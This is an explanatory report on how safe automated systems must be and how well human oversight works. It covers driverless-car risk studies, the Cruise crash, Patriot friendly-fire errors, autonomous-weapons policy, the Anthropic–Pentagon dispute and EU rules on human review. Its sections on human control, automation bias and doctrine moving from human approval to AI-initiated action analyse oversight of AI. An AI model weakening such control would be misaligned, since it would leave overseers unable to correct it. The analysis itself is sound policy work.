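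Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) summarizes studies in which psychologists instead asked people directly to rate dozens of hazards. Two groups of qualities explained many of the ratings. One was dread, which people felt towards hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. The other was unfamiliarity, meaning that a hazard was new, hard to observe or poorly understood. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it, while experts paid more attention to expected deaths.

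Slovic also argued that the damage from an accident depends on what people think it reveals. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, yet it did enormous harm to the nuclear industry because people concluded that experts did not have the technology under control. There is good reason to read a driverless crash the same way, because if one car's software fails to recognize a pedestrian, every car with that software may have the same fault, whereas a driver who falls asleep reveals little about other drivers.

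### Four to five times as safe

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, tried to measure how much safer people want driverless cars to be than human-driven ones. They surveyed 499 people in China, asking half about human-driven cars and half about driverless ones. Each person rated how acceptable they found road-crash risks of different frequencies, such as "for every 10,000 persons per year, 1 person died". The researchers then compared the frequencies that equal shares of each group accepted to calculate how many times safer driverless cars had to be, so respondents did not have to name a figure themselves.

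The risk of death that people accepted from driverless cars was four to five times lower than the risk they accepted from human drivers. Half of them also wanted the risk to be about a hundred times lower than in current traffic. Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. On average, the accepted risk of death there was 5.5 times lower for driverless cars than for human drivers, compared with 4.7 times lower in the Chinese data. For injuries, it was 4.0 times lower in South Korea and 2.4 times lower in China.

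These answers are probably better evidence of relative distrust than of the risk people will actually tolerate. Half of the Korean respondents accepted human driving only if it killed no more than 1 in 100,000 people a year. The real rate was 8.5 per 100,000, yet Koreans continue to drive. In China, the real rate was about 90 times the risk that half of the respondents accepted. The interviewers recruited people in places such as parks and shopping malls, so the samples may not represent either country.

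Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride, either with a human driver or in a driverless car, and told both groups that the driving was as safe as the human average. The students accepted less risk from the driverless car because they trusted it less. Fear did not explain the difference, which is some evidence against dread as the main reason people demand more safety from driverless cars. If trust is the problem, a company would gain more by letting outsiders check its safety record than by making the car feel less frightening.

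Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, found another reason in three studies with 4,566 participants. People overestimate how safely they drive, and the safer they think they are, the more safety they demand from a driverless car. Someone who thinks they drive three times as safely as average would not want to switch to a car that is only twice as safe as average.

Some of this demand is reasonable. Suppose one driver in ten causes half of all crashes. The other nine each cause about 56% as many crashes as the average driver, so 90% of drivers really are safer than average. They would increase their risk by switching to a car that is only 20% safer than the average driver. This could justify asking for a car nearly twice as safe as the average driver, but not one four or five times as safe.

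People may also object to machines for reasons that better performance would not remove. Across nine studies in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) found that people disliked letting machines make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they thought machines could neither fully think nor feel. The aversion persisted even when the decisions turned out well. Limiting the machine to advice seemed to help somewhat. But the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four experiments from 2025, with 2,604 participants, in which people also distrusted moral advice from AI, especially if it favored the greater good over the individual. Most driving involves no moral dilemma, so these results probably matter more for a weapon or a medical system than for a taxi.

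Recent research suggests that people still distrust driverless cars. In a 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association, 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving car, and about six in ten were afraid to ride in one. DG Cities' *Latest Government steer on self-driving vehicles* reports an older British survey in which 30% of people expected self-driving vehicles to be safer than ordinary ones and 44% did not. Belief in their safety rose by 15 percentage points among people who attended a live trial, but 68% of attendees had believed in it beforehand, so they were far from typical.

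The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) explored the British standard in six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Participants broadly accepted the careful and competent driver as a benchmark once they understood that such a driver is better than average. But when they discussed particular accidents, they often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. They said they distrusted information that came directly from manufacturers, and they put most trust in independent certification and real-world results. The workshops were too small to measure national opinion, but they suggest that the public may see a crash as a breach of the standard even when the regulator does not.

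### Releasing the cars early

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, argues against delaying driverless cars until they are several times safer than human drivers, as regulators might do if the public demanded it. It compares releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, under different assumptions about how fast the cars improve and how quickly people adopt them. Early release saved more lives in most of the modeled scenarios, in some cases hundreds of thousands more over several decades. Waymo cites the study as a reason not to wait for perfect technology.

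Releasing driverless cars early saves lives in two ways. Slightly safer cars prevent some deaths immediately, and their experience on the road can help engineers build much safer ones sooner. The second effect can easily be larger. Liu, Wang and Vincent reply that early release could also delay those much safer cars, since crashes by barely safer ones may provoke an overreaction that puts people off the technology.

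As a rough calculation, suppose driverless cars take over a tenth of US driving, in which human drivers would kill about 3,270 people a year. Cars that are 10% safer would save 327 lives a year, or 3,270 in ten years. Cars that are 90% safer would save about 2,940 a year. If a public backlash delayed the better cars by a little over 13 months, it would cancel ten years of benefit from the early ones. If early experience brought the better cars forward by the same amount, it would double that benefit. So how the companies and the public react to the first bad accident matters more to the argument than whether the first cars are 10% or 20% safer than human drivers.

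### Cruise, October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the taxi was programmed to pull over, so it drove on for about 20 feet with the woman underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

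Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because a stopped car blocks traffic and may cause another crash. But the rule depended on the car correctly interpreting what had just happened, and nobody had to check this before the car moved. Moving was the irreversible action for the woman under the car, and the car could easily have stayed stopped for a few more minutes while a remote worker looked at the cameras.

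Cruise's staff showed regulators a video of the accident but did not point out that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise later hired a law firm, which found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing that part. On October 24 California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Two days later the company stopped its driverless service throughout the United States, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

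General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was not the only cause. Still, the crash led Cruise to go from running taxis in several cities to running none within a month, even though a human driver had started it and nobody died. A more open company might have kept its permits or recovered them sooner.

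The case only partly supports the warning about early release, because the damage stayed largely within one company. Waymo, which was running driverless taxis in San Francisco at the same time, kept its permits and has now driven more than 82 million miles in the Bay Area.

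## Weapons that select and attack targets on their own

Unlike a driverless car, a weapon kills when it works as intended, so the error to worry about is an attack on the wrong target. The US military defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Air defense crews have used systems close to this for decades because an incoming missile can leave them a minute or less to respond.

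### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to shoot them down. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and its crews could also fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. It had no general role against aircraft.

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on March 23, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, and the display showed a missile coming straight at the battery's crew. The crew fired, instantly killing both men in the aircraft.

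The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. The computer checked for certain flight paths and for the lack of a reply to an electronic identification signal. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than only those Iraq was known to have. A Tornado that had started its descent and did not reply to the signal met these criteria.

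The crew had about one minute to decide and little to check the classification against:

- They sent the encrypted identification signal, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit.
- All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted signal, but the battery did not have the codes for it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery, and they had no wider picture of the aircraft around them.

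Almost everything the crew knew about the target came from the system whose output they were supposed to check. By contrast, the US officers who dismissed the false missile warning of November 1979 could compare it with separate satellite and radar data.

The Tornado would probably have survived if the crew had waited, because the computer would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognizing false alarms. The crew followed their rules of engagement, and the inquiry listed those rules among eight contributing factors, along with the training and the route the aircraft had to fly.

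In April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot, Nathan White, who was returning to his aircraft carrier (The Register, 2004). The system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. In a third incident, according to Fox News, a Patriot mistakenly tracked a US fighter, and the pilot bombed the radar in response.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, found that the encrypted identification system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises. Air defense systems also shared far less data than people assumed. The Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile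 friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also become less skilled at tracking other air traffic because they had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years.

The Patriot's error rate per flight was low. It shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about 1 in 20,000. The board pointed out that with 60 batteries in the field, Patriots may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could happen. But the batteries rarely had a real target. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and almost certainly destroyed all of them. Two of the 11 targets they engaged, or 18%, were therefore friendly. The hospital trial of the defibrillator showed the same effect on a smaller scale.

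The two rules for firing also had different results, which the overall figure doesn't show. All nine real targets were ballistic missiles. In the published findings, the only target identified as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado, which was an aircraft.

The board recommended more operator involvement and control, along with new software, displays and training. The software, displays and training probably matter more, because the Tornado's crew died even though a person had decided to fire. A second person looking at the same display under the same instructions would most likely have agreed. How many errors a final human decision catches depends on what the person can find out in the time available.

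### Errors of acting and errors of waiting

An air defense crew could avoid every wrong shot by never firing, but then missiles would kill the people it was protecting. Armed forces therefore weigh friendly fire and civilian deaths against the losses from acting too late.

The delegation threshold, c/(hL), can include this in c, the cost of a review. For a company that is mostly the reviewer's time, but in combat it is mostly the harm that may happen during the delay. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a minute's delay lets an attack kill ten soldiers. The minute then costs 0.1 lives on average. If a wrong shot kills an aircrew of two and the check catches half of the wrong shots, checking is worthwhile only if the chance that the target is friendly is above

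0.1 / (0.5 × 2) = 10%.

If the chance of such a deadly delay is only 0.01%, the threshold drops to 0.1%. The same weapon should therefore fire more readily under heavy attack than when attacks are rare. The Defense Science Board criticized the Patriot's settings on this point.

This sum counts every life equally, but military law does not. It allows an attack that will foreseeably kill civilians, as long as the harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. There is no agreed formula for weighing the two. Pentagon policy accordingly defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack, including civilian harm beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A weapon could kill civilians in many attacks and still have an error rate of zero by this definition.

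A recent US memorandum on defenses against drones explicitly treats delay as a risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed it on September 28, 2026, after a surge of unauthorized drones over US bases. According to ExecutiveGov, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. Anyone who rejects a request must send a signed explanation to the task force in charge of these defenses. Legal reviews of such weapons should finish within 10 days of the reviewers having the information they need, and officials should give interim approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the task force's spokesman describing this as "treating administrative delay as risk". A corrected version from November 5 tells officials to record delays and refusals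 as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

The memorandum addresses a real bias toward delay. An official who approves a weapon that later hits the wrong target can expect an investigation, while nobody is likely to trace a successful drone attack back to the official who delayed an approval. But the incentives balance only if someone records the harm from acting too soon as carefully as the harm from delay. The Cipher Brief reports that in February 2026, border officers near El Paso used a Pentagon laser to shoot down metallic party balloons they had mistaken for drug cartel drones. That mistake did little harm, but shooting down a small aircraft by mistake would do much more.

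The department says the memorandum does not change the rules for using counter-drone systems, so it speeds up approval of the equipment but not the decision to shoot. Faster approval still carries risk, because reviewers have to find faults such as the Patriot's overly broad criteria before deployment. The Patriot's crew had no time to find that fault afterwards. The memorandum also forbids the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The effect of this rule depends largely on whether officials treat a new enemy or busier airspace as a material change.

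### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It permits autonomous weapons under certain conditions. Designers must ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force.

The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander can also exercise judgment beforehand, by setting a rule for where, when and against what kind of target to activate a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for leaving the phrase as ambiguous as it had been in 2012. A flexible word is practical because a ship under attack by dozens of missiles cannot wait for a person to approve every shot, while a drone searching a city for one vehicle usually can. But it also leaves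 nobody outside the Pentagon able to tell when a weapon breaks the directive's rule.

The directive is more specific about procedure. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces receive it. Among other things, they verify that

- the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator;
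- its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- trained operators can understand what it is doing and switch it off;
- testers have tried it under realistic conditions, including likely countermeasures by an enemy;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways;
- lawyers have reviewed it.

Substantial changes to the algorithms, the targets or the environment require a new review, which is stricter than the counter-drone memorandum seems to be.

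Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews. One exemption covers systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. A Patriot battery that protects a base from missiles would probably qualify, although the Patriot has the best-documented failures. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. The directive does not apply to mines or autonomous cyber weapons at all, so it would not restrict an AI agent that attacked an enemy's computers.

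The directive contains no numerical error rate. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected. The under secretary for research oversees the creation of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but the directive doesn't specify them. Its glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, rather than reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

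A single acceptable error rate for all weapons would make little sense, since the acceptable rate depends on how much harm waiting would cause. It would also be hard to verify. With two errors in 41,000 flights, the 95% upper limit on the Patriot's error rate is about 1 in 6,500 flights, but this applies only to the Patriot as it was in 2003, in the airspace of that year. The next enemy may try to cause errors by using aircraft that imitate friendly ones or drones that look like birds, and past trials can't establish the error rate against such an enemy.

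Still, the Pentagon could set limits for defined conditions. It could require that an air defense system wrongly target no more than 1 in 10,000 friendly flights in a specified set of exercises and simulations. Testers could show this with 30,000 flights and no errors. Airliner regulators cannot test for one catastrophic failure in a billion hours either, but designers must add redundancy and justify their assumptions to meet that limit, which the word "acceptable" does not require them to do.

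### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, openly disputed who decides what is acceptable. The military had been using Anthropic's technology on classified networks, including for operations in Iran. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the military from using the technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the company had to allow any use that the Pentagon considered lawful. President Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth tried to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued.

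Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for what he called "fully autonomous weapons" and that humans should make the final decision to use force. A Pentagon official later told Bloomberg, in a story that NDTV republished, that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets."

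If both statements are accurate, the two sides disagreed more about who could rule out future uses than about what the military was doing. The Pentagon has a reasonable case because elected governments answer for national defense, and a supplier with a veto over lawful uses could disrupt an operation or set military policy without a public mandate. Anthropic also has a reasonable case. Limiting use to what is lawful is a weak safeguard when US policy already permits fully autonomous weapons after a review and the Pentagon can rewrite that policy itself. A company may also know more than its customer about how often its model fails.

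Neither the company nor the military proposed an acceptable error rate. If the objection is that a model is not reliable enough yet, someone will eventually have to specify how reliable it must be and in which tests. Otherwise the company can always ask for more reliability, and the military can declare the model ready at any time.

### New doctrine and an overdue directive

In April, the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on how US forces choose targets. It did not announce the revision, but Bloomberg obtained the text and reported on it in June. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." This would replace a final human decision with human supervision. In the long term, according to the doctrine, the speed of war and adversaries' AI "may require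 the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems."

These passages are in a chapter about the future and do not permit handing over decisions now. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them, and keeps commanders responsible for the results whatever tools they use. It includes new material on reducing harm to civilians. The Pentagon had recently announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could prevent such errors, for example by checking each target against public maps and flagging anomalies for a person. Such a check adds a layer of review and is compatible with a final human decision.

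On June 5, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the president gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The update should ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities." The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) notes that the memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, which settles the question behind the Anthropic dispute in the government's favor for future contracts. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid revision could endanger US troops and allies, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if it shortened testing or limited commanders' use of judgment.

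The deadline for the update was September 3, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it, so some details of the 2023 rules may no longer be in force. Meanwhile, the military has continued preparing to use more autonomous systems. In late September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programs. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command's planners want it to begin operating by October 2027.

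Congress has considered putting the main rules into law, which would prevent the Pentagon from changing them on its own. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense act that would do this, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds that operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the weapon must record how it selected its targets. It would also ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology.

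The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This may be its most useful part, because estimating an error rate requires counting errors. The military would also have to count correct decisions, since ten wrong attacks in 100 engagements is a much higher error rate than ten in 100,000. But the office that would judge whether the weapons work as expected faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

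### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries support adopting binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where no country has a veto, had backed a call for negotiations.

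As a compromise, the conference agreed that a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, then recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews explains. The experts had reached consensus on some elements of such an instrument before the conference. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that governments had missed an opportunity.

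Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate outside the convention, for instance through the General Assembly. States also negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention. A treaty on autonomous weapons might similarly create a norm, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and their autonomous weapons would be among those that matter most.

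### The case for each position

The Red Cross says humans must keep control over decisions to use force. It wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the others. A system like the Patriot could remain legal under these rules if it attacked only missiles.

The argument starts from existing law, which requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These judgments depend on circumstances that can change within seconds, as when a soldier surrenders or a bus stops beside a tank. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where, and so cannot make these judgments about the actual attack. An artillery crew may not see its target either, but a person has chosen it. There is also a moral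 argument that the decision to kill a person should be made by someone who could have refused.

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has long argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge. A robot has none of these motives, and because nobody dies if an enemy destroys it, it can wait for stronger evidence about a target before firing. Arkin thinks robots should be judged against soldiers' actual, often bad, conduct in war.

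The Tornado case gives this argument some support. The Patriot crew fired to protect themselves, and a battery without people in it could have waited another minute, risking only a radar. But software misidentified the plane, and the crew's trust in the software made the error fatal. Arkin's comparison also lacks data. Waymo can use police records to compare its cars with human drivers over millions of miles, but no army publishes how often its soldiers shoot the wrong person per decision to fire, so nobody can show that a machine does better.

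Other governments see no need for a new treaty because humanitarian law already applies to every weapon, including autonomous ones. An indiscriminate attack is illegal whether a person or a program carries it out, and commanders remain responsible for the weapons they use. A treaty that defined autonomy badly might ban missile defenses that save lives, or become obsolete as the technology changed. It would also be hard to enforce, since the difference between a drone that needs human approval to attack and one that does not may be a few lines of code, and states that complied could lose to those that cheated.

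Existing law covers the result of an attack in detail but barely addresses how much a person must know beforehand. So states can all promise to obey the law and still disagree about whether a commander may send a weapon to spend six hours searching a city for targets. A treaty could limit time, area and type of target, and some of these limits would be easier for outsiders to observe than the weapon's code.

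### What better performance would settle

These positions partly address different questions, because some objections concern how often autonomous weapons fail and others would apply even to a weapon that never failed.

| Objection | Would a lower error rate answer it? |
|---|---|
| The weapon mistakes friends or civilians for enemies | Yes, if the tests resemble the war |
| It behaves unpredictably in new conditions | Yes, but only with evidence from many different conditions |
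| An enemy can deceive it | Partly, because the enemy will look for new tricks |
| Nobody is clearly to blame for a wrongful death | No, though the law could assign responsibility |
| Criminals and armed groups could acquire such weapons | No, and more effective weapons would make this worse |
| A machine should not decide to kill a person | No |

Anthropic's argument about reliability belongs in the first two rows and would weaken as the models improved, but its view that humans should make the final decision might not. The Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons also depends on how well the weapons perform, whereas its proposed ban on weapons that target people would apply even if the weapons never made a mistake. Bigman and Gray's studies suggest that much of the public shares the objection in the last row.

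Responsibility is harder to assign. People were involved at every step that led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew, but the causes included broad criteria, missing codes, poor training, a hidden electrical fault and several others. Blame can therefore be unclear even without autonomous weapons, and these weapons make it less clear by removing the one person who clearly decided to fire. A state could accept liability for every wrongful attack by its machines, which would help victims but not satisfy those who think an individual should answer for a killing.

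Many campaigners want the rules to require "meaningful human control", a stricter standard than "appropriate levels of human judgment." Governments have not agreed on what meaningful human control is. At a minimum, a person would need enough information to recognize a wrong target, enough time to use it, and a real chance to refuse. The Patriot crew could refuse, but their control was not meaningful because they lacked the information and had been taught not to use the time they had.

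Better performance does not provide this kind of control and may weaken it, because people pay less attention to a system that is almost always right. Better displays, independent sensors and practice with false alarms would help more, but not when a missile is ten seconds away. In that case, people can control the weapon only through rules they set beforehand, such as the area it covers, how long it stays active and what it may attack. The criteria the British inquiry wanted, based on the missiles Iraq actually had, would have been rules of this kind.

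## European law that requires a human decision

European law applies an idea similar to the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about loans, jobs and public services. The Pentagon can decide for itself what its phrase means, but people can go to court over the European rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has restricted fully automated decisions since 2018. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds rules for the people who oversee AI systems. Both laws involve human reviewers partly to catch a machine's errors.

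### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. The article protects people, so it could apply to an AI agent that rejects job applicants but generally not to one that deletes a company's files.

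A machine may still decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The human review may therefore come only after the machine has decided. A bank can reverse a loan refusal a week later, but by then the applicant may have lost the house they wanted to buy. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) also objects that many people don't know they can ask for a review.

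The SCHUFA ruling (*OQ v Land Hessen*, Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023) made it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by adding an employee who always agrees with the machine. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but would not disclose the weight of each factor, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

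The court ruled that the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, neither company would have had to explain the score, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The judges also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

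Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on this factual finding about how banks behave. The judges did not say how often a bank would have to depart from the score for the result to change. DataGuidance reports that Hamburg's data protection authority thinks the reasoning could extend to AI systems that prepare decisions for people, if the systems' suggestions play a significant role.

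Some regulators' guidance, which Green criticizes, also treats decisions as automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. But the rate of agreement is a poor measure of attention. Suppose a system decides 10,000 applications and gets 100 wrong. A perfect reviewer reverses those 100 and agrees with the system 99% of the time. A reviewer who reverses 1,000 decisions at random agrees 90% of the time and so looks more independent, but corrects about 10 errors and introduces about 990.

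The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 so that it is no longer a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights network EDRi (2026). EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) notes that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but talks with the European Parliament can't begin until Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

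### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. It does not require a person to approve every output, so human supervision can be enough. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as appropriate,

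- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- interpret its output correctly;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Where EU or national lawmakers consider two checks disproportionate, they can exempt police, border and asylum authorities, although a mistake by these authorities can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

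A second check adds less if both reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of wrong matches, but one wrong match in ten involves people who look so alike that no reviewer would notice the error. Together, the two reviewers would miss about 11% of wrong matches, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. The act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of the two reviewers to be the person operating the system.

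The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the act lists, including recruitment and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

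Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 sets a minimum share of errors that the human must catch. Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is, but there is no matching duty to measure the accuracy of the person who oversees it. The standard for defibrillators, by contrast, sets minimum accuracy figures that cover both kinds of error. An overseer who knows about automation bias but still misses nine errors in ten could satisfy much of Article 14's wording, although a court might decide that this was not effective oversight.

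### Whether reviewers catch errors

Green collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on the human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasized a person's discretion to overrule the machine, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without precisely defining "meaningful". He compared the policies with published research and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. The collection isn't a representative sample, since ten of the documents concern controversial US tools for criminal justice and child welfare. Green also does not calculate an average effect.

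The research he cites includes cases of people trusting algorithms too much and too little. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges frequently overruled algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

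Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice, attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to follow its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among the most knowledgeable.

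A company that tries to meet the AI Act's requirements with a short training course might therefore only turn distrust into overconfidence. But the researchers did not assign people different levels of knowledge, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the pattern. The participants were also members of the public who risked nothing by being wrong, unlike the Patriot crews in Iraq.

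The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone analyzed 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, a small to moderate loss. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while results were more promising when the task was to create something, such as a text.

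When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by an average of 0.46 standard deviations over people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

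There is a simple reason why it is hard to improve on an accurate machine. With p again as the machine's error rate, h as the reviewer's catch rate and f as the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes, review of a yes-or-no decision reduces the number of errors only if

hp > f(1 − p).

Suppose the reviewer corrects half of the machine's errors. If the machine is wrong 20% of the time, review helps as long as the reviewer wrongly overturns fewer than 12.5% of its correct decisions. At an error rate of 2%, that limit falls to about 1%. An equally careful reviewer can therefore improve the results of an old system but worsen those of a more accurate version.

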